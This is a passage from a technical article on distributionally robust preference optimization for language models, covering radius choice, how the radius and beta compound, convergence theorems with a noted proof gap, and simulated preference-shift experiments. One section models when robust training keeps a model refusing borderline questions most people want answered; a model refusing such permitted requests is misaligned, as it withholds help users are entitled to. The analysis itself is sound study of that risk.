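Once the ball includes an even split, the best margin is 0, as with DPO-PRO on contested pairs, and widening the ball further does not change the model. A radius of 0.83, the smallest that contains the reversal, therefore gives the same model as a radius of 0.223. A margin of 0 halves the loss for the reversed population, but the best model for that population would have a loss of 0.50.

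### How much people's preferences differ

Survey data show roughly how large realistic shifts are. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) published the country-by-country answer shares behind GlobalOpinionQA in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41.2% of Americans chose the economy, against 48.67% of people in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. With all other answers grouped together, the KL divergence from the American answers is 0.011 nats for Turkey and 0.37 for Russia. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, about 31% of both Americans and Russians said yes, so the divergence between the two countries on that answer is near zero. A single radius for "users in another country" would have to average over these differences.

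Durmus and colleagues wanted to know whose opinions a model's answers resemble, so they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model and each country and did not need a KL radius between countries. Survey opinions also differ from preferences between responses. Someone who puts the economy first may still prefer a balanced answer, and in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's choices in every country centered roughly on the balanced response.

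PRISM comes closer to the preferences that DPO learns from. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. Of the clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. But the ratings differed even when the prompt was the same, for example when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. So at least for this sample, a change in who uses the model looks more like a shift in labels than in prompts, which favors methods that put the uncertainty in the labels. However, the participants all spoke English, and many had been asked to raise something controversial.

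Model rankings also changed with the population. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another gained seven in Africa. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from 100 random participants also varied a good deal. In their representative American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the models they saw. Much of the disagreement is therefore within a single population and would remain even if deployment matched the training data exactly.

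Calculating a radius from ratings like these is simple, but it requires many labels for the same comparison. PRISM has one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least 10, but ten labels are still few. If two groups of ten people have identical preferences, chance differences between their votes produce an estimated KL divergence of about 0.1 on average, nine times that of the shift from American to Turkish opinion. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't remove this error, because KL divergence is never negative, so the chance differences can't cancel. An estimate would have to subtract the excess or pool similar prompts.

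### Careless annotators

When the labels contain errors, the target is the clean data. If 10% of the pairs have wrong labels, removing them gives a clean dataset whose KL divergence from the full dataset is log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, so a KL ball of that radius contains it. The robust loss is then a valid upper bound on the clean loss. But the same radius also allows the wrong labels to grow from 10% to 26% of the weight, and if they have the highest losses, the worst case increases their weight. Deployment has no annotators, so a dataset with more labeling errors doesn't correspond to any future population.

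An error rate of 10% may be low. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave to similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on more than half of such pairs, and the median annotator in PluriHarms, another dataset, on about a third. Not all of this is carelessness, because the prompts weren't identical, and PRISM used a slider from 1 to 100 with hidden numbers, so a 15-point gap may mean little. Still, a radius estimated from disagreement between two groups will include this inconsistency unless the same people also answer twice.

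The χ² balls that Kim and colleagues use for DPO-PRO need a radius of 0.25 to include a shift in a preference probability from 80% to 60%, and 2.25 to include a reversal to 20%. The largest radius in their UltraFeedback experiments was 0.1, which covers small drifts and careless labeling, but not a population that disagrees with the original annotators.

### What a Wasserstein ball adds

A Wasserstein ball contains several shifts that a KL ball around a dataset does not, and the ground metric determines which ones. A French translation of an English prompt is close under a metric based on meaning but far under edit distance, so a ball of the same radius may cover French-speaking users under one metric but not the other.

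Wasserstein distance also ignores how plausible a shift is. Suppose flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, so that moving a share of people from one answer to the other adds exactly that share to W₁. Reversing a 55/45 split then takes a distance of 0.10, and reversing a 99/1 consensus takes 0.98, about ten times as much. The corresponding KL divergences from the true population are 0.02 and 4.5, a ratio of more than 200. A Wasserstein ball wide enough to reverse close questions can therefore also contain shifts that reverse a smaller number of questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to give someone dangerous medical advice. With one recorded label per pair, the KL ball around the dataset excludes all reversals, including these.

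Moving a recorded prompt to either of two new prompts at the same distance adds the same amount to the Wasserstein distance, even if thousands of people would type one and nobody would type the other. If only the prompt moves and the responses stay, the Wasserstein ball can contain a medical question paired with two answers about code and a label marking one as better. A KL ball around the dataset keeps each prompt with its own responses.

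Adversarial prompts are the one case where deployment contains an adversary. An attacker looks for a prompt on which the finished model fails, much as the inner maximization does. A KL ball excludes such prompts if the dataset contains none. If 0.1% of the pairs are attacks, raising them to 5% takes a KL divergence of 0.15, the same as tripling a 10% group. A Wasserstein ball can include unseen attacks because it limits only how far the data moves on average. But WDPO's gradient penalty is accurate only for short moves, and attackers have no reason to stay close to ordinary prompts. A limit on the average loss also permits rare failures, since an extra loss of 7 on one prompt in a thousand raises the average by only 0.007.

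### Choosing a radius without deployment data

A trainer can't use held-out pairs from the same source to determine how large a shift to prepare for, but there are other ways to make the choice less arbitrary.

One way to choose the radius is to name a shift and compute the radius needed to include it. A company that expects its share of medical questions to grow from 10% to 30% needs a KL radius of at least 0.15. This requires only a count of the topics and a guess about the future, which other people can dispute. With KLDPO, the trainer also has to solve for the temperature at each step, as Jin and colleagues do for spans of a response.

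Another way to choose the radius is to leave out part of the existing data, such as one country or the latest months, train on the rest at several radii, and see which radius gives the lowest loss on the missing part. Repeating this for every country shows how much the best radius varies. The method also works for Wasserstein balls, where the size of the radius is hard to interpret. The length of the gap matters, since Seegmiller and Preum found that the shift in prompts grew with the time between training and test. For a model that will be in use for a year, leaving out only the final month would make the radius too small. The method can't account for kinds of change that the data have never shown, and it can't be used on a dataset without dates or annotator information.

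A trainer who can't predict future shifts can still decide how much extra loss to accept if preferences stay the same, then choose the largest radius within that limit. In the table for the 80/20 question, a radius of 0.028 raises the loss by about 0.03 when preferences don't change, and a radius of 0.105 raises it by about 0.09. Choosing the radius this way doesn't show how likely a shift is.

For KLDPO, reading the pairs that receive the most weight can also help in judging the radius. If they look like questions from a real group of users, the radius may be sensible. If they are mostly garbled prompts and obvious labeling mistakes, the radius is probably too large, because the worst case doesn't represent any population the model will encounter. WDPO can't be checked this way because its altered examples are shifted embeddings, which people can't read.

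## Whether the radius and β compound into excessive caution

Ordinary DPO already uses β to limit how far the model moves from the reference policy, and a larger β keeps it closer. Robust methods add a radius, usually without changing β. If the radius also keeps the model close to the reference policy, training may barely change the model. Whether it does depends on the ambiguity set. The formulas in the next three subsections are short derivations from the published losses, not results quoted from the papers.

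### With uncertain labels, the restraints multiply

TPO's label radius gives every pair with a single label a best margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so the best gap is

h = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / β.

| Radius ρ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 294 | 29 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 139 | 14 | 2.8 |

Doubling β halves the gap at every radius ρ, and raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts it by 53% at every β. The two reductions therefore multiply when a trainer adds a radius and also raises β.

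The radius and β don't always compound into excessive caution. At ρ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, training can multiply the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by up to about 6 trillion. At β = 0.5 the limit is 361, or about 5.9 in log-odds. Two long responses can easily differ by more than 5.9 in log-probability under the reference policy, and if the rejected one starts that far ahead, the model still favors it after training.

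The limit also matters only if training gets near it. At β = 0.01, a gap of 50 gives a margin of 0.5, where TPO's push is 0.33 at ρ = 0.05 and ordinary DPO's is 0.38, so the radius would make little difference in a short run. At β = 0.5, the same radius stops the push on the pair completely at a gap of 5.9.

Lowering β can't always undo the radius's effect on contested questions. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 reduces the best gap on an 80/20 question by 48%, and cutting β by about half restores it. But on a 65/35 question at the same radius, the best margin is 0, so the best gap is 0 whatever β is.

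### KL reweighting depends on the ratio of β to τ

With KLDPO, which puts no such ceiling on pairs with a single label, β changes the strength of the reweighting. For small margins the loss is about log 2 − βh/2, so a pair's weight is proportional to

exp(−βh/(2τ)).

The reweighting depends only on the ratio β/τ, so a trainer who raises β from 0.01 to 0.1 has to raise τ tenfold to keep it the same. If one pair's log-ratio gap is larger than another's by 2τ/β, its weight is smaller by a factor of e. If the gaps in a batch are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the implied radius, which is the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, is about (βs/τ)²/8.

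The table applies this to the settings that Xu and colleagues published for their LLaMA models, all of which use β = 0.01. The spread s = 5 is an assumption, and a spread of 1 would make the radii 25 times smaller.

| τ | Model size (parameters) | Extra gap that cuts the weight by a factor of e | Implied radius if s = 5 | β at which DPO is equally restrained on contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
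| 0.1 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 1 billion | 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 8 billion | 2 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 3 and 8 billion | 1 | 12.5 | 2.0 |

A radius of 0.13 is close to the 0.15 needed for a group to grow from 10% to 30% of the data. No reweighting of a batch of 128 pairs can reach a radius of 12.5, because the maximum is log 128 ≈ 4.9, so at that setting a few pairs would get nearly all the weight. The larger models therefore trained against a far more extreme worst case than the smallest one, unless their gaps varied much less.

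The last column shows that the two restraints multiply on contested questions. There, KLDPO's best margin is τ/(1 + τ) times that of ordinary DPO, which has the same effect as raising β by a factor of (1 + τ)/τ. A β of 0.01 is permissive on its own, allowing DPO a margin of up to 139 on an 80/20 question. With τ = 0.005, KLDPO's best margin on that question is 0.69, which only doubles the odds of the majority's answer.

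On other pairs, β = 0.01 restrains the model very little. While margins are small, β only rescales the whole gradient, and Adam, the optimizer Xu and colleagues used, largely cancels this by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. The margin reaches 1 only at a gap of 100. Until then, the learning rate and number of steps probably do more than β to keep the model near the reference policy.

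### WDPO's penalty shrinks with the square of β

WDPO's code squares an input gradient that contains a factor of β, so the penalty shrinks roughly with β², while the ordinary loss's gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap shrinks only with β. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 for GPT-2 models trained on emotional text and β = 0.01 for the LLaMA models. At the same ρ₀, the smaller β divides the penalty by 100 and its strength relative to the loss by 10.

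Suppose a pair has a margin of 0 and its log-ratio gap has an input gradient of size 200. With ρ₀ = 0.005, the penalty is 0.5 at β = 0.1, which is comparable to the loss of 0.69, but only 0.005 at β = 0.01, which is negligible. Raising β thus strengthens both the smoothing and the pull toward the reference policy. A trainer who wants to change only one has to adjust ρ₀ as well.

For log-linear policies, the exact penalty is ρβ‖θ − θ₀‖. With this penalty, the best margin for a single pair whose feature vectors are a distance of 1 apart is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which doesn't depend on β and is the same as under TPO's label radius. WDPO's squared penalty doesn't produce this limit because it shrinks as the margin grows.

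### Reading β as a radius

The claim by Wu and colleagues that DPO is already robust, and that β reflects the noise in the reference policy, rests on reading β as a radius. They limit the policy to a KL radius η around the reference policy, and relate the two parameters by

β* = √(Var/(2η)),

where Var is the variance of the reward over the reference policy's responses. The formula is exact if the rewards are normally distributed and otherwise holds approximately for small η. With a variance of 1, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1 and a radius of 50 to β = 0.1.

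But the problem inside this radius is to find the policy with the highest reward, so a larger η gives the policy more room to pursue reward without preparing it for anything going wrong. In an appendix comparing DPO with distributionally robust optimization, Wu and colleagues note that DPO maximizes reward, whereas the usual target is a loss. The same formula gives KLDPO's implied radius, with the variance of the loss in place of Var and τ in place of β. Shrinking either τ or β enlarges the corresponding radius, but only a smaller τ makes training more pessimistic, because it shifts weight toward the pairs with the highest loss. A smaller β shifts probability toward the responses with the highest reward.

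Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this interpretation. They corrupted only the supervised fine-tuning that produces the reference policy and left the preference pairs unchanged. On movie reviews, they mixed in text from a GPT-2 model that had not been fine-tuned. When all the fine-tuning text came from that model, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On Anthropic's dialogue data, they fine-tuned on rejected responses instead of preferred ones, and the best β fell as the share of rejected responses rose. A trainer with a poor reference policy should therefore lower β to let the model move further from it, but these results are little evidence about shifts in the preference data. When they flipped preference labels instead, lowering β did not restore performance to the level reached with clean data.

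There is a worst-case reading of β, but with the opposite sign. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = min over r̃ of E_π[r̃],

where r̃ ranges over the reward functions for which e^((r − r̃)/β), averaged over the reference policy's responses, is at most 1. (This rearranges a standard variational formula for the KL divergence.) A larger β admits more pessimistic reward functions, so it means more caution. The protection concerns rewards that are too high, especially on responses the reference policy rarely writes. A radius around the preference data addresses different errors, so a trainer might reasonably want both.

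### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar responses

β gives only limited protection against an inflated reward. Suppose the reference policy writes a response once in 10,000 times. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of log 10,000 ≈ 9.2 from the reference, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.92. If the estimated reward of this response is too high by 2, and all responses otherwise score equally, the optimal policy writes it almost every time.

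*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that KL regularization is too weak to prevent this kind of overfitting. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to regularize with the χ² divergence, which averages π/π₀ over the policy's responses and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 1,000 to the χ² average. With a plain χ² penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy in the example raises the rare response's probability from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

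This is pessimism about the reward, and it hurts if the rare response really is better by 2. The χ² policy then writes that response only about once in 900 times, while the KL policy writes it almost always. But the pessimism lets Huang and colleagues prove that χPO learns well from data that covers the responses of one good policy, rather than those of every policy it might consider. Their argument also gives a reason to doubt that DPO is already cautious enough. However, none of the data radii penalizes a response merely for being rare, so adding a radius doesn't replace χPO's penalty.

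In practice, the scale of a penalty may matter as much as its form. Wu and colleagues replaced the KL penalty in DPO with others and compared win rates on Anthropic's dialogue data. KL gave 54.4% at β = 0.1 and 55.4% at β = 0.15, while one α-divergence gave 41.2% at β = 0.1 and 58.5% at β = 0.000001. They conclude that the divergences perform comparably once β is tuned. A β chosen for one penalty can therefore work poorly for another.

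### What the extra caution costs

An experiment has to vary β and the radius together to separate their effects. Wu and colleagues varied β with β′ fixed at 1, and varied β′ in a separate test. They report that Dr. DPO improved accuracy at every β they tried and that fixing β′ removes the need for much tuning. But the small-margin calculation applies to Dr. DPO too, so how strongly it discounts suspicious pairs depends on β/β′ and still changes with β when β′ is fixed. For example, with β′ = 1 and two pairs whose log-ratio gaps are 20 and −20, the first pair gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at β = 0.1, but only 1.2 times at β = 0.01.

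Xu and colleagues used a single β within each group of runs, and Kim and colleagues used the same β in their UltraFeedback and public health experiments. In both cases, a robust method may have done better under noise simply because it moved the model less, and ordinary DPO with a larger β might have done as well. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each method.

The clearest harm from a large radius appears in the clean-label results of Kim and colleagues. On UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO's average reward-model score at ρ = 0.1 was 781, against 877 for DPO. At ρ = 0.008 and 0.03 it was 924 and 913, so a small radius didn't hurt. On the public health task, DPO-PRO trailed DPO by 20 points at ρ = 0.1, the only radius they tried there.

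Their examples from noisy training also show how caution changes what a model writes. One instruction asked for priority for midday calls and for users registered through a nonprofit. The DPO model's reward function counted calls from 10:30 to 12:30 as well as from 12:30 to 3:00, while DPO-PRO's counted only the later slot. Another instruction asked for preference for both young and elderly beneficiaries. The DPO model's function also rewarded low education and low income, while DPO-PRO's dropped the income terms but kept the education terms. Kim and colleagues present the narrower readings as robust to ambiguity. That is fair for the income terms, which nobody asked for. But a health worker who considers 11:30 midday would get a reward function that leaves out some of the calls they wanted to prioritize.

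With KLDPO, excessive caution may hurt performance on some tasks but not others. On MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model of Xu and colleagues scored 0.44 after DPO, 0.36 after KLDPO at τ = 0.01 and 0.34 at τ = 0.005. Nearly all of the drop came from two of the three subtasks, placing objects and allocating teams. Both values of τ give extreme weights if the log-ratio gaps vary by several units, so the model may have learned mostly from a few unusual pairs. The same KLDPO models scored well above DPO on instruction following and math, so the drop does not reflect a general loss of ability.

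None of this measures needless refusals. These papers mainly report win rates, reward scores and benchmark accuracy, and a model that had begun to decline ordinary questions would score lower on them. Theory gives some idea of when refusals would persist. Suppose the reference policy refuses a borderline question half the time, and most annotators prefer an answer. The table shows how often the best policy still refuses if it chooses only between refusing and answering.

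| Share preferring an answer | β | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 65% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 65% | 0.5 | 22% | 50% |

When nine in ten people want an answer, the radius makes no practical difference at β = 0.1 but more than quadruples refusals at β = 0.5. When people are more divided, the radius is enough by itself to preserve the reference policy's behavior, whether that is refusing or answering. If the reference policy answered 99% of the time and 65% of people preferred a refusal, DPO-PRO would leave the answer rate at 99%.

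## What the convergence and worst-case theorems guarantee

The case for accepting this extra caution rests partly on mathematics, since several robust methods come with theorems. The word "guarantee" covers three claims in these papers, and proving one does not establish the others:

- Estimation: as the dataset grows, the parameters that minimize the robust loss on the dataset approach those that minimize it on the nominal distribution.
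- Optimization: the training algorithm reaches parameters whose robust loss is close to the minimum.
- Deployment: the average loss in deployment is at most the robust loss, if the deployment distribution lies in the ambiguity set.

### The estimation theorems for WDPO and KLDPO

Xu and colleagues prove an estimation theorem for each of their methods, under the same assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, with a feature vector ψ(x, y) of length at most 1 for every prompt and response.
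- The parameter vector θ has length at most B.
- The data cover every direction of the feature space. Write v = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) for the difference between the two responses' features. Under every distribution in the ball, the average squared component of v in any direction must be at least λ. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the dual formulas.)

Let θ_W minimize the WDPO loss on the nominal distribution and θ̂_W minimize it on n pairs. Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

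‖θ̂_W − θ_W‖² ≤ √(8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n)),

where K = log(1 + e^(4βB)) is the largest possible loss on a pair and γ = β²e^(4βB)/(1 + e^(4βB))² is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss.

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix a parameter vector. By the Wasserstein dual, the robust losses on the dataset and on the nominal distribution differ by no more than two averages of a bounded function do. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n bounded numbers strays from its expected value, puts that difference at √(K² log(2/δ)/(2n)) or less.
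2. Under the coverage assumption, the average loss curves upward at a rate of at least γλ in every direction, for every distribution in the ball. The robust loss is the maximum of these averages, so it curves at least as much.
3. Apply step 1 to both θ̂_W and θ_W. The robust loss of θ̂_W then exceeds the minimum by at most twice the difference in step 1. Because of the curvature, a small excess loss means a small distance.

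The last step explains the rate. The excess loss shrinks like n^(−1/2) and limits the squared distance, so the distance shrinks like n^(−1/4). Halving the distance takes 16 times as many pairs. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/2), at which halving takes 4 times as many. (Their DPO bound also contains a regularization term, which has to shrink like 1/n for this rate to hold.)

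The same three steps would also give n^(−1/4) for ordinary DPO, so the slower rate is not evidence that robustness needs more data. A sharper argument is available for ordinary DPO because its gradient has a simple formula. Xu and colleagues could not extend that argument to the robust loss, and they leave open whether a better rate is possible.

### How many pairs the WDPO bound needs

With β = 0.1, B = 1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, we get γ = 0.0024 and K = 0.913, and the bound on the squared distance is about 206,000/√n. For 100,000 pairs, this means the two parameter vectors are at most 26 apart, but they can never be more than 2 apart because both have length at most 1. It takes about 2.7 billion pairs for the bound on the distance to drop below 2, and lowering it to 0.1 would take 160,000 times as many.

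The result depends heavily on the constants. The table changes one at a time.

| Setting | Pairs needed before the bound is informative |
|---|---|
| β = 0.1, B = 1, λ = 0.01 | 2.7 billion |
| β = 0.01 | 15 trillion |
| λ = 0.001 | 270 billion |
| B = 5.5 | 130 million |

The last row looks better only because the parameters may now be 11 apart, and that distance is easier to improve on. Getting the distance below 2 would still take about 120 billion pairs. B = 1 is also restrictive because it caps the margin at 0.4, which limits the model's preferences to 60 to 40, compared with 90 to 10 at B = 5.5.

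Some of the looseness is avoidable, because Step 1 uses the largest loss, K, as the range of the bounded function. With margins between −0.4 and 0.4, the losses lie between 0.513 and 0.913, so the range is only 0.4. Using 0.4 instead of K cuts 2.7 billion to about 510 million.

DPO's own bound is also uninformative at ordinary dataset sizes. With the same constants and 100 features, it falls below a distance of 2 only at about 71 million pairs. The calculation is therefore weak evidence about whether WDPO works in practice. It shows only that the theorem gives no reason to expect WDPO to work with 10,000 or 100,000 pairs.

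The guarantee weakens mostly when the bound on loss is converted into a bound on parameter distance. At 100,000 pairs, the proof bounds the excess robust loss by 0.008, which is small compared with the starting loss of 0.69. Dividing by the curvature γλ, here 0.000024, makes the bound on parameter distance too large to be useful. A trainer who cares only about the loss can skip that division and does not need the coverage assumption.

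### The exponential constant for KLDPO

Theorem 2 gives KLDPO the same n^(−1/4) rate, with K² replaced by τ_max² · exp(L/τ_min). Here L is an upper bound on the loss, and τ_min and τ_max are lower and upper bounds on the optimal temperature in the KL dual. Both temperature bounds are universal constants in the theorem statement, but τ_min is problem-specific in the proof. The difference matters because the error bound grows exponentially with 1/τ_min.

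The exponential appears because KLDPO's dual averages exp(l/τ) instead of the loss itself, and Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of what is averaged. It also has a statistical cause, since at a low temperature a few rare pairs with high losses can dominate the robust loss, and a sample may contain too many or too few of them. Xu and colleagues note that similar constants appear throughout the theory of KL-robust reinforcement learning.

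The printed constant is too small because the proof uses exp(L/τ) where Hoeffding's inequality requires its square, exp(2L/τ). With the temperature fixed at 0.1 and the other constants as before, the printed bound becomes informative at about 300 billion pairs, and the corrected one at about 2.7 quadrillion. A more careful proof could greatly reduce the corrected requirement, because only the spread of the losses should matter, not their size. With a spread of 0.4, the requirement falls to about 92 billion pairs. At lower temperatures, the exponential dominates again.

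### A gap in the proof

Step 1 holds for a parameter vector chosen before seeing the data, but step 3 applies it to the minimizer θ̂_W, which is fitted to that same data. In the 2025 version of the paper, the lemma behind step 1 begins with "Fix any θ", and the proof does not justify extending it to θ̂_W.

The single-parameter inequality does not account for the fact that parameters chosen to minimize the loss on a dataset owe some of their low loss to luck. The same thing happens when choosing among coins. A fair coin flipped ten times has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads every time. But if 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, the one with the most heads has about a 62% chance of showing ten heads.

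A smaller gap of the same type concerns the dual variable. Xu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality at one value of this variable and claim that the bound holds for all values at once because K does not depend on the variable. That does not follow, but the function being averaged only rises as the variable rises, so a standard argument should repair the step with a larger constant.

Repairing the main gap costs more. The proof has to control the difference between the two losses for all allowed parameters simultaneously, and the number of distinct parameter vectors to control grows with the dimension d. Jian and Yang do this in their theorem for TPO. With one group and no label radius, their bound is

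‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 2 · √{ [2A√(d/n) + K√(log(2/δ)/(2n))] / (γλ) },

where θ* minimizes TPO's loss on the nominal distribution and A is K times a slowly growing factor and a constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified. Deleting the term with d gives exactly the bound in Theorem 1, so that term is the price of the missing step. With C = 1 and 100 features, the requirement rises from 2.7 billion pairs to about 790 billion. The n^(−1/4) rate survives, which makes the flaw one of constants and dimension, not of the overall conclusion.

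With several groups, the bound depends on the size of the smallest one. In Jian and Yang's test of group shift, that group had 3% of the pairs, which makes the bound 2.4 times looser than if all the pairs were in one group. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because TPO's group radius limits how much weight the smallest group can receive. An intermediate step of their proof uses that limit, but the final theorem uses the worst group instead.

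The TPO theorem covers a version of the method with a fixed penalty on moving prompts instead of a ball with a fixed radius, so it does not simply repair the WDPO theorem. It still assumes log-linear policies and coverage.

Both papers also treat the training pairs as independent draws, but one annotator usually labels many pairs. Anthropic's dialogue data, for example, came from 115 people. If annotators differ systematically, the sample size that matters for robustness to a change in users is closer to the number of annotators than the number of pairs.

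### Why text rarely meets the assumptions

The coverage assumption, which Xu and colleagues call "moderately restrictive", seems much more restrictive than that for text. Since v has length at most 2, its average squared components over d perpendicular directions add up to at most 4, so λ is at most 4/d. With 4,096 features, λ is below 0.001, and the bound requires at least 280 billion pairs. Theorem 1 therefore depends on the dimension through λ, even though d does not appear in it.

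Coverage must also hold under every distribution in the ball, including those the inner maximization picks. Suppose a feature records whether a response gives a dose for a medicine, and the two responses differ on it in 1% of the pairs. Dropping those pairs changes the distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01 and leaves no information about the feature. A ball with a radius of 0.15, enough for a group to grow from 10% to 30%, contains a distribution without coverage for any feature that differs in fewer than 14% of the pairs, which includes most distinctive words and topics.

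A Wasserstein ball has the same problem, because the worst case can shrink the feature differences instead of dropping pairs. If the ground metric is the distance between feature differences and p = 2, a radius ρ reduces coverage from λ₀ in the training data to (√λ₀ − ρ)². With λ₀ = 0.01, a radius of 0.05 reduces coverage to 0.0025, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by 16, and a radius of 0.1 reduces it to zero. So a radius large enough to matter for deployment may also invalidate the theorem.

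Uncertainty sets that change only the labels, as in DPO-PRO and TPO's label step, avoid this conflict because the feature differences don't depend on the labels. The training data still have to cover every direction.

The curvature argument in step 2 also relies on the log-linear assumption, which makes h linear in θ. Xu and colleagues say that their analysis extends to neural networks with smooth outputs. But for policies that aren't log-linear, the second derivative of the loss has an additional term, −βσ(−m) times the second derivative of h, which can make the loss curve downward. A language model produces this term even if training changes only its last layer, because it normalizes its probabilities at every token, and those normalizers differ between the two responses, so they don't cancel in h.

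### Reaching the minimum

The estimation theorems concern exact minimizers of the robust loss. Xu and colleagues say their analysis applies to any solver that can optimize this loss, which leaves open whether such a solver exists for a language model. Their own code minimizes approximations of it, so even a perfect run would reach a different minimizer from the one in the theorems.

Wu, Qian and colleagues analyze the solver for their listwise method, which trains on rankings. For log-linear policies and a fixed dataset, the robust loss is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima. They prove that ordinary stochastic subgradient steps, followed by averaging the parameters over the run, give an expected excess loss of at most

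2B · √(4k² + s²/b) / √T

after T steps, if the features have length at most 1. Here k is the number of responses in a list, b is the batch size, and s measures the noise in the gradient. With B = 1, two responses and no noise, this is 8/√T, so 640,000 steps bring the loss within 0.01 of the minimum. With four responses it takes 2.56 million. These steps can reuse the same examples, and the minimum is the one on the dataset, so the theorem does not say how the model does on new pairs.

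The paper on the listwise method compares its guarantee with the one Mandal and colleagues proved for robust DPO with total variation. As summarized there, the total variation method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within ε of the minimum, each on a batch of roughly 1/ε² pairs, or about 1/ε⁴ pairs in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε = 0.01 requires batches of 10,000 pairs and a total of 100 million pairs, compared with a total of 10,000 for the listwise method.

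Mandal and colleagues' method probably needs large batches because it weights pairs relative to one another, and small batches distort those weights, as they do for KLDPO. The listwise method finds the worst ranking of each list separately, so every list contributes correctly whatever the batch size. Wu, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods guard against different things, which limits what comparing their rates can show.

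When the current policy generates the candidate responses, the objective is no longer convex, and the convergence guarantee becomes weaker. It ensures only that training gets close to a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be where the loss is lowest. Training a neural network has the same difficulty even with fixed data.

### The deployment guarantee

The guarantee that matters most to a trainer is that a model's expected loss on any preference distribution in the ambiguity set is at most its robust loss. This follows directly from the definition of the robust loss as the maximum over that set. It doesn't require a log-linear policy, coverage or convergence, and it also holds for models trained with ordinary DPO.

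The reference policy has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, under every distribution. The minimizer of the robust loss therefore has an average deployment loss of at most 0.69 under any distribution in the set, though this bound doesn't extend outside the set. Ordinary DPO has no such bound. On the earlier 80/20 question, its loss exceeded 0.69 once the share preferring sympathy fell to 60%.

The trainer computes the robust loss around the dataset, but the guarantee is for a ball around the nominal distribution. As the dataset grows, the loss the trainer computes converges to the robust loss around the nominal distribution.

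Held-out pairs make this connection without the gap in the proof. Training did not use them, so the inequality for a fixed parameter vector applies to the finished model. For a KL ball, the dual then gives a bound at any temperature τ:

deployment loss ≤ τρ + τ log E[exp(l/τ)] + sampling error.

If a large held-out set had the same mix of margins as the four pairs (3, 1, 0 and −2), the first two terms of the bound at τ = 1 would add up to ρ + 1.16. A shift of size 0.105 could then raise the loss to at most 1.27, plus sampling error. If the losses span a range of 0.4, the sampling error with 10,000 held-out pairs is about 0.007 at τ = 1 and 0.07 at τ = 0.1. A language model's losses have no such range limit, so the trainer would have to cap them, and the bound would cover only the capped loss. This check takes one pass over the held-out data and works for any trained model, but the trainer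 still has to supply ρ.

### From the loss to the text

If all these theorems applied with small constants, the trained model would write nearly the same text as one trained on unlimited data with the same robust objective. For log-linear policies, parameter vectors 0.1 apart give every response the same probability to within a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22. The text could still be poor, however. On contested questions, a large enough KL radius keeps the reference policy's odds even if they favor a poor answer, and more data from the same population doesn't change this.

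The deployment guarantee is also limited to the loss on responses from the old sampling policy, or slight alterations of them, while users read responses that the trained policy writes. The model can have a low loss and still give most of its probability to a response that nobody compared.

Even for the given pairs, a low loss puts only a loose limit on how many are misordered. A wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so a robust loss of 0.3 could still leave up to 43% of deployment pairs in the wrong order.

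None of these theorems bounds the quality of generated text, whether judged by helpfulness, accuracy or harm. Huang and colleagues' result for χPO comes closer because it concerns the true reward of the trained policy's own responses, but it assumes that prompts and preferences stay the same as in training.

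## How preference shift is simulated, and what the experiments found

No theorem bounds the quality of the text a model writes, so the case for robust training depends on experiments. Experimenters can't sample future users, so they train on one set of preferences and test on another that they construct. Usually a reward model, rather than people, supplies the preferences in both sets.

### Mixing two emotions

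Xu and colleagues built their smallest test from the Emotion dataset, a collection of short English texts with emotion labels. They trained a GPT-2 classifier to score texts for five emotions and used its anger and fear scores as two rewards. Another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same texts, wrote two continuations of each four-token prompt. The reward behind the preference labels was

α · anger + (1 − α) · fear,

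or, in another version, anger^α · fear^(1−α). In training α was 0.1, so the labels mostly favored the more fearful text. At test time they raised α, which gives anger more of the weight.

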